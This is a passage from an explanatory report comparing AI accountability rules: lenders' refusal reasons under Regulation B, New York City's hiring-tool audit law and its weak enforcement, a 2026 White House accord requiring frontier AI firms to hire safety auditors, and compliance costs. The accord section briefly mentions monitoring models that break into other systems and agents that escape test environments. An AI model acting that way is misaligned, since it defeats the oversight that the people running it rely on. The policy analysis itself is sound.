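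Suppose an applicant got 10 points for income and 12 for debts. People who only just qualified averaged 20 and 18, so she fell short by 10 points on income and 6 on debts. All applicants averaged 22 and 28, so compared with them she fell short by 12 and 16. The main reason for her denial is income by the first method and debts by the second, and both methods are lawful. Choosing a reference applicant for Shapley values raises the same problem. With only two factors, the lender would list both. But the commentary advises against giving more than about four reasons, so with 40 factors the choice of method can determine whether a reason is listed at all.

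A second change in 2026 matters more for fairness. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes a rule, in effect since 21 July, that removes the "effects test" from the regulation. Under that test, a lender could be liable for a policy that looked neutral but disadvantaged one group, such as women, much more than others, even if the lender had not intended to discriminate. Refused applicants still have a right to be told why, but comparing refusal rates between groups is now less useful for challenging a lender.

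An applicant can sue for any losses, plus punitive damages of up to $10,000. There is little evidence about how accurate the notices are. The CFPB had to address the checklist, which suggests that some lenders were ticking the nearest box, but this doesn't show how many. A regulator could find out by sampling letters and rerunning the models, much as the consumer association's auditor would under the bank's promise.

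### New York's audits that few employers publish

New York City's Local Law 144 relies on publication rather than letters to individuals. It applies to employers that use automated tools to assess candidates for jobs or promotion. *NYC Local Law 144* (N'dure, 2026) lists three duties for these employers: commissioning an independent bias audit every year, publishing a summary on their website, and notifying candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, and penalties start at $500.

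As *Null Compliance* (2024) explains, the audit required by Local Law 144 measures only whether a tool produces different results by race and gender, so it would not reveal that the tool rejects older or disabled candidates. The main figure is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool passes 50 of every 100 men and 36 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 36/50, or 0.72. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The law requires an employer with a ratio of 0.72 to publish the number, but not to change or drop the tool.

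Few employers published audits under New York City's AI audit law. Fleischer-Black reports in *NYC AI Audit Law* that lawyers, auditors and journalists who looked for published audits in the law's first months found them from only five companies. *Null Compliance* then reported a more systematic search, in which students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers' websites. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit (5 percent) and 12 had posted a notice (4 percent), according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. The researchers later wrote to the employers to let them correct any mistakes.

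The 95 percent of these employers that posted no audit were not necessarily breaking the law. Some probably used no such tools. Others may have used them and decided that the law did not apply, because it covers a tool only if it plays a predominant role in the decision. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* points out that employers can properly say they are not covered if they make sure that human managers play that role. Employers make this judgement themselves and don't have to publish it, so an outsider who finds no audit on a website can't tell whether the employer should have posted one. The researchers call this result "null compliance".

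This discretion also skews which audits the public sees. Most published audits showed ratios within the regulators' rule of thumb, but Consumer Reports mentions forthcoming research suggesting that many hiring tools do not meet it. An employer can commission an audit, see a ratio of 0.72, give its managers slightly more say in hiring decisions and publish nothing. Suppose 100 employers have their tools audited, and 60 get good results and 40 get bad ones. If half of those with good results publish and none of the others do, the public will see 30 audits, all with good results.

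The city could have used its powers to check more than the companies' websites. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, examined how well the responsible city department had enforced the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective", and mentions poorly handled complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the department reviewed 32 companies and found one possible breach, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17. A court might not have confirmed all of these possible breaches, but differences of opinion don't easily explain such a large gap.

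According to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department also had particular trouble when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit. Those employers are the most likely to be in breach. Candidates who receive no notice seldom know that software rejected them, so they have no reason to complain. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has promised to adopt most of the recommendations.

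More inspections would probably achieve more than higher fines. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, and each violation after the first carries a penalty of up to $1,500, so an employer that used a tool unlawfully for 250 working days could owe as much as $374,000. If an audit costs $20,000, complying is cheaper if the chance of getting caught exceeds about 5 percent. When that chance is close to zero, even a fine ten times as high would hardly matter.

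The law has still changed some employers' conduct. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* found that some had stopped using the tools, even though nobody was enforcing the law. Whether this helped candidates depends on what replaced the software. A manager skimming 400 CVs may be more biased than the tool, and no law requires anyone to publish impact ratios for managers' decisions.

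### Hiring an auditor by 31 December

For the most advanced models, the US government has relied on agreement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems.
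- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The accord created no legal requirements, though its text mentions the possibility of later laws. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) wrote in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord made industry self-regulation Washington's answer to a series of safety failures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks welcomed it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

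The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to several. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House statement. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance.

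These undertakings are more definite than most AI principles, because anyone will be able to ask in January whether Meta has hired an auditor, and whom. Oddly, though, the auditor arrives a month before the standards are due, and the board committee may review compliance on the day they take effect. The companies also write the standards themselves, so an auditor can confirm that a company follows them without having any basis for judging whether they are good enough.

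Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the accord sets no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The auditors cannot delay a release under the accord, and their reports go to the board, so outsiders will learn the findings only if the company chooses to share them. The 2023 White House commitments had a similar weakness, since researchers who scored them could count only what companies had decided to publish.

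Such an audit could still be worth having. A director who has read in an auditor's report that agents can escape from a test environment will find it harder to claim ignorance after an accident, and a court or legislative committee might later demand the report. American consumer protection law forbids deceptive claims, so a company that advertised an audit it had never commissioned would run a real legal risk. Three additions would make the promise much easier to judge: a date for the first report, a public summary by the auditor, and a rule that the company must announce when it dismisses its auditor.

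### Duties or paperwork

Supporters of regulation argue that law turns empty promises into duties, while sceptics reply that it mostly produces paperwork. The rules differ so much that each side can find examples among them to support its view.

| Rule | Who must tell whom what | Sanction | In force in December 2026? | Known compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | A company tells a person who asks how it used her data in an automated decision | Fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover; compensation | Yes | Single cases, such as CK's |
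| AI Act, Article 86 | The user of a high-risk system tells an affected person what part it played | Set by each country | Unclear | None to measure yet |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Developers document systems for customers and authorities | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | No; from December 2027 | None to measure yet |
| Regulation B | A lender tells a refused applicant the main reasons | Damages; action by regulators | Yes | No reliable overall figure |
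| Local Law 144 | An employer publishes a yearly audit and notifies candidates | $500 to $1,500 per violation | Yes | 14 audits among 267 employers in 2024 |
| White House accord | An auditor reports to the company's board | None | Voluntary | First deadline is 31 December |

The sceptics are right about Local Law 144 so far. An employer can satisfy it with a table of ratios that few candidates will ever see, and can often avoid even that. This weakness is specific to the law's design, which lets employers decide privately whether it applies to them. Lenders have no such choice under Regulation B, because every refusal triggers the duty to explain. The explanation goes to the applicant, who knows her own income and has a motive to read it. She can therefore complain if the letter contains a false figure, whereas a misleading audit summary may go unchallenged on a website for years.

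CK's case supports both sides. Without the GDPR, she would have had no legal claim with which to challenge Dun & Bradstreet's remark about "equal weighting". But although she won in 2019, she still had no explanation when the Court of Justice ruled in 2025. The ruling will help other applicants much more than it helped her, because they can now quote it in their first letter. Consumer organisations therefore have a good reason to bring such cases, since few people would spend years in court over a phone contract for the benefit of strangers.

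Rules can also make earlier promises easier to judge, because outsiders should judge a promise by what it adds to the legal minimum. For example, a US bank that advertises explainable lending is promising nothing new unless it offers more than Regulation B requires, such as telling rejected applicants what change would have led to approval.

### Who pays

Companies are the first to pay for compliance, and the cost weighs most on small ones. In 2021 the European Commission estimated in its impact assessment for the AI Act that complying would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, or roughly 4 percent of its value, and that checking compliance could cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Organisations using the system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. The Commission was proposing the law and made these estimates before the final text existed.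 A study for the Commission estimated that a developer without a quality management system, which the act also requires, would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up.

Such a fixed cost hardly matters to a large bank. If explaining refusals cost €200,000 a year for software, testing and staff, a bank that refuses 80,000 people a year would pay €2.50 per refusal, while a lender that refuses 800 would pay €250. The small lender could avoid most of this cost by using a scorecard, because extracting reasons from one costs almost nothing. A duty to explain therefore also adds a modest cost to using a complex model, which a lender will accept only if the model earns more than it costs to explain.

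The public pays for enforcement, and New York shows what happens when the funding is too low. If nobody pays for checking, the people the rule was meant to protect have to discover that software was involved, ask the right question, recognise a bad answer and find a lawyer. A company that wants to save money on explanations can expect most of them to give up.
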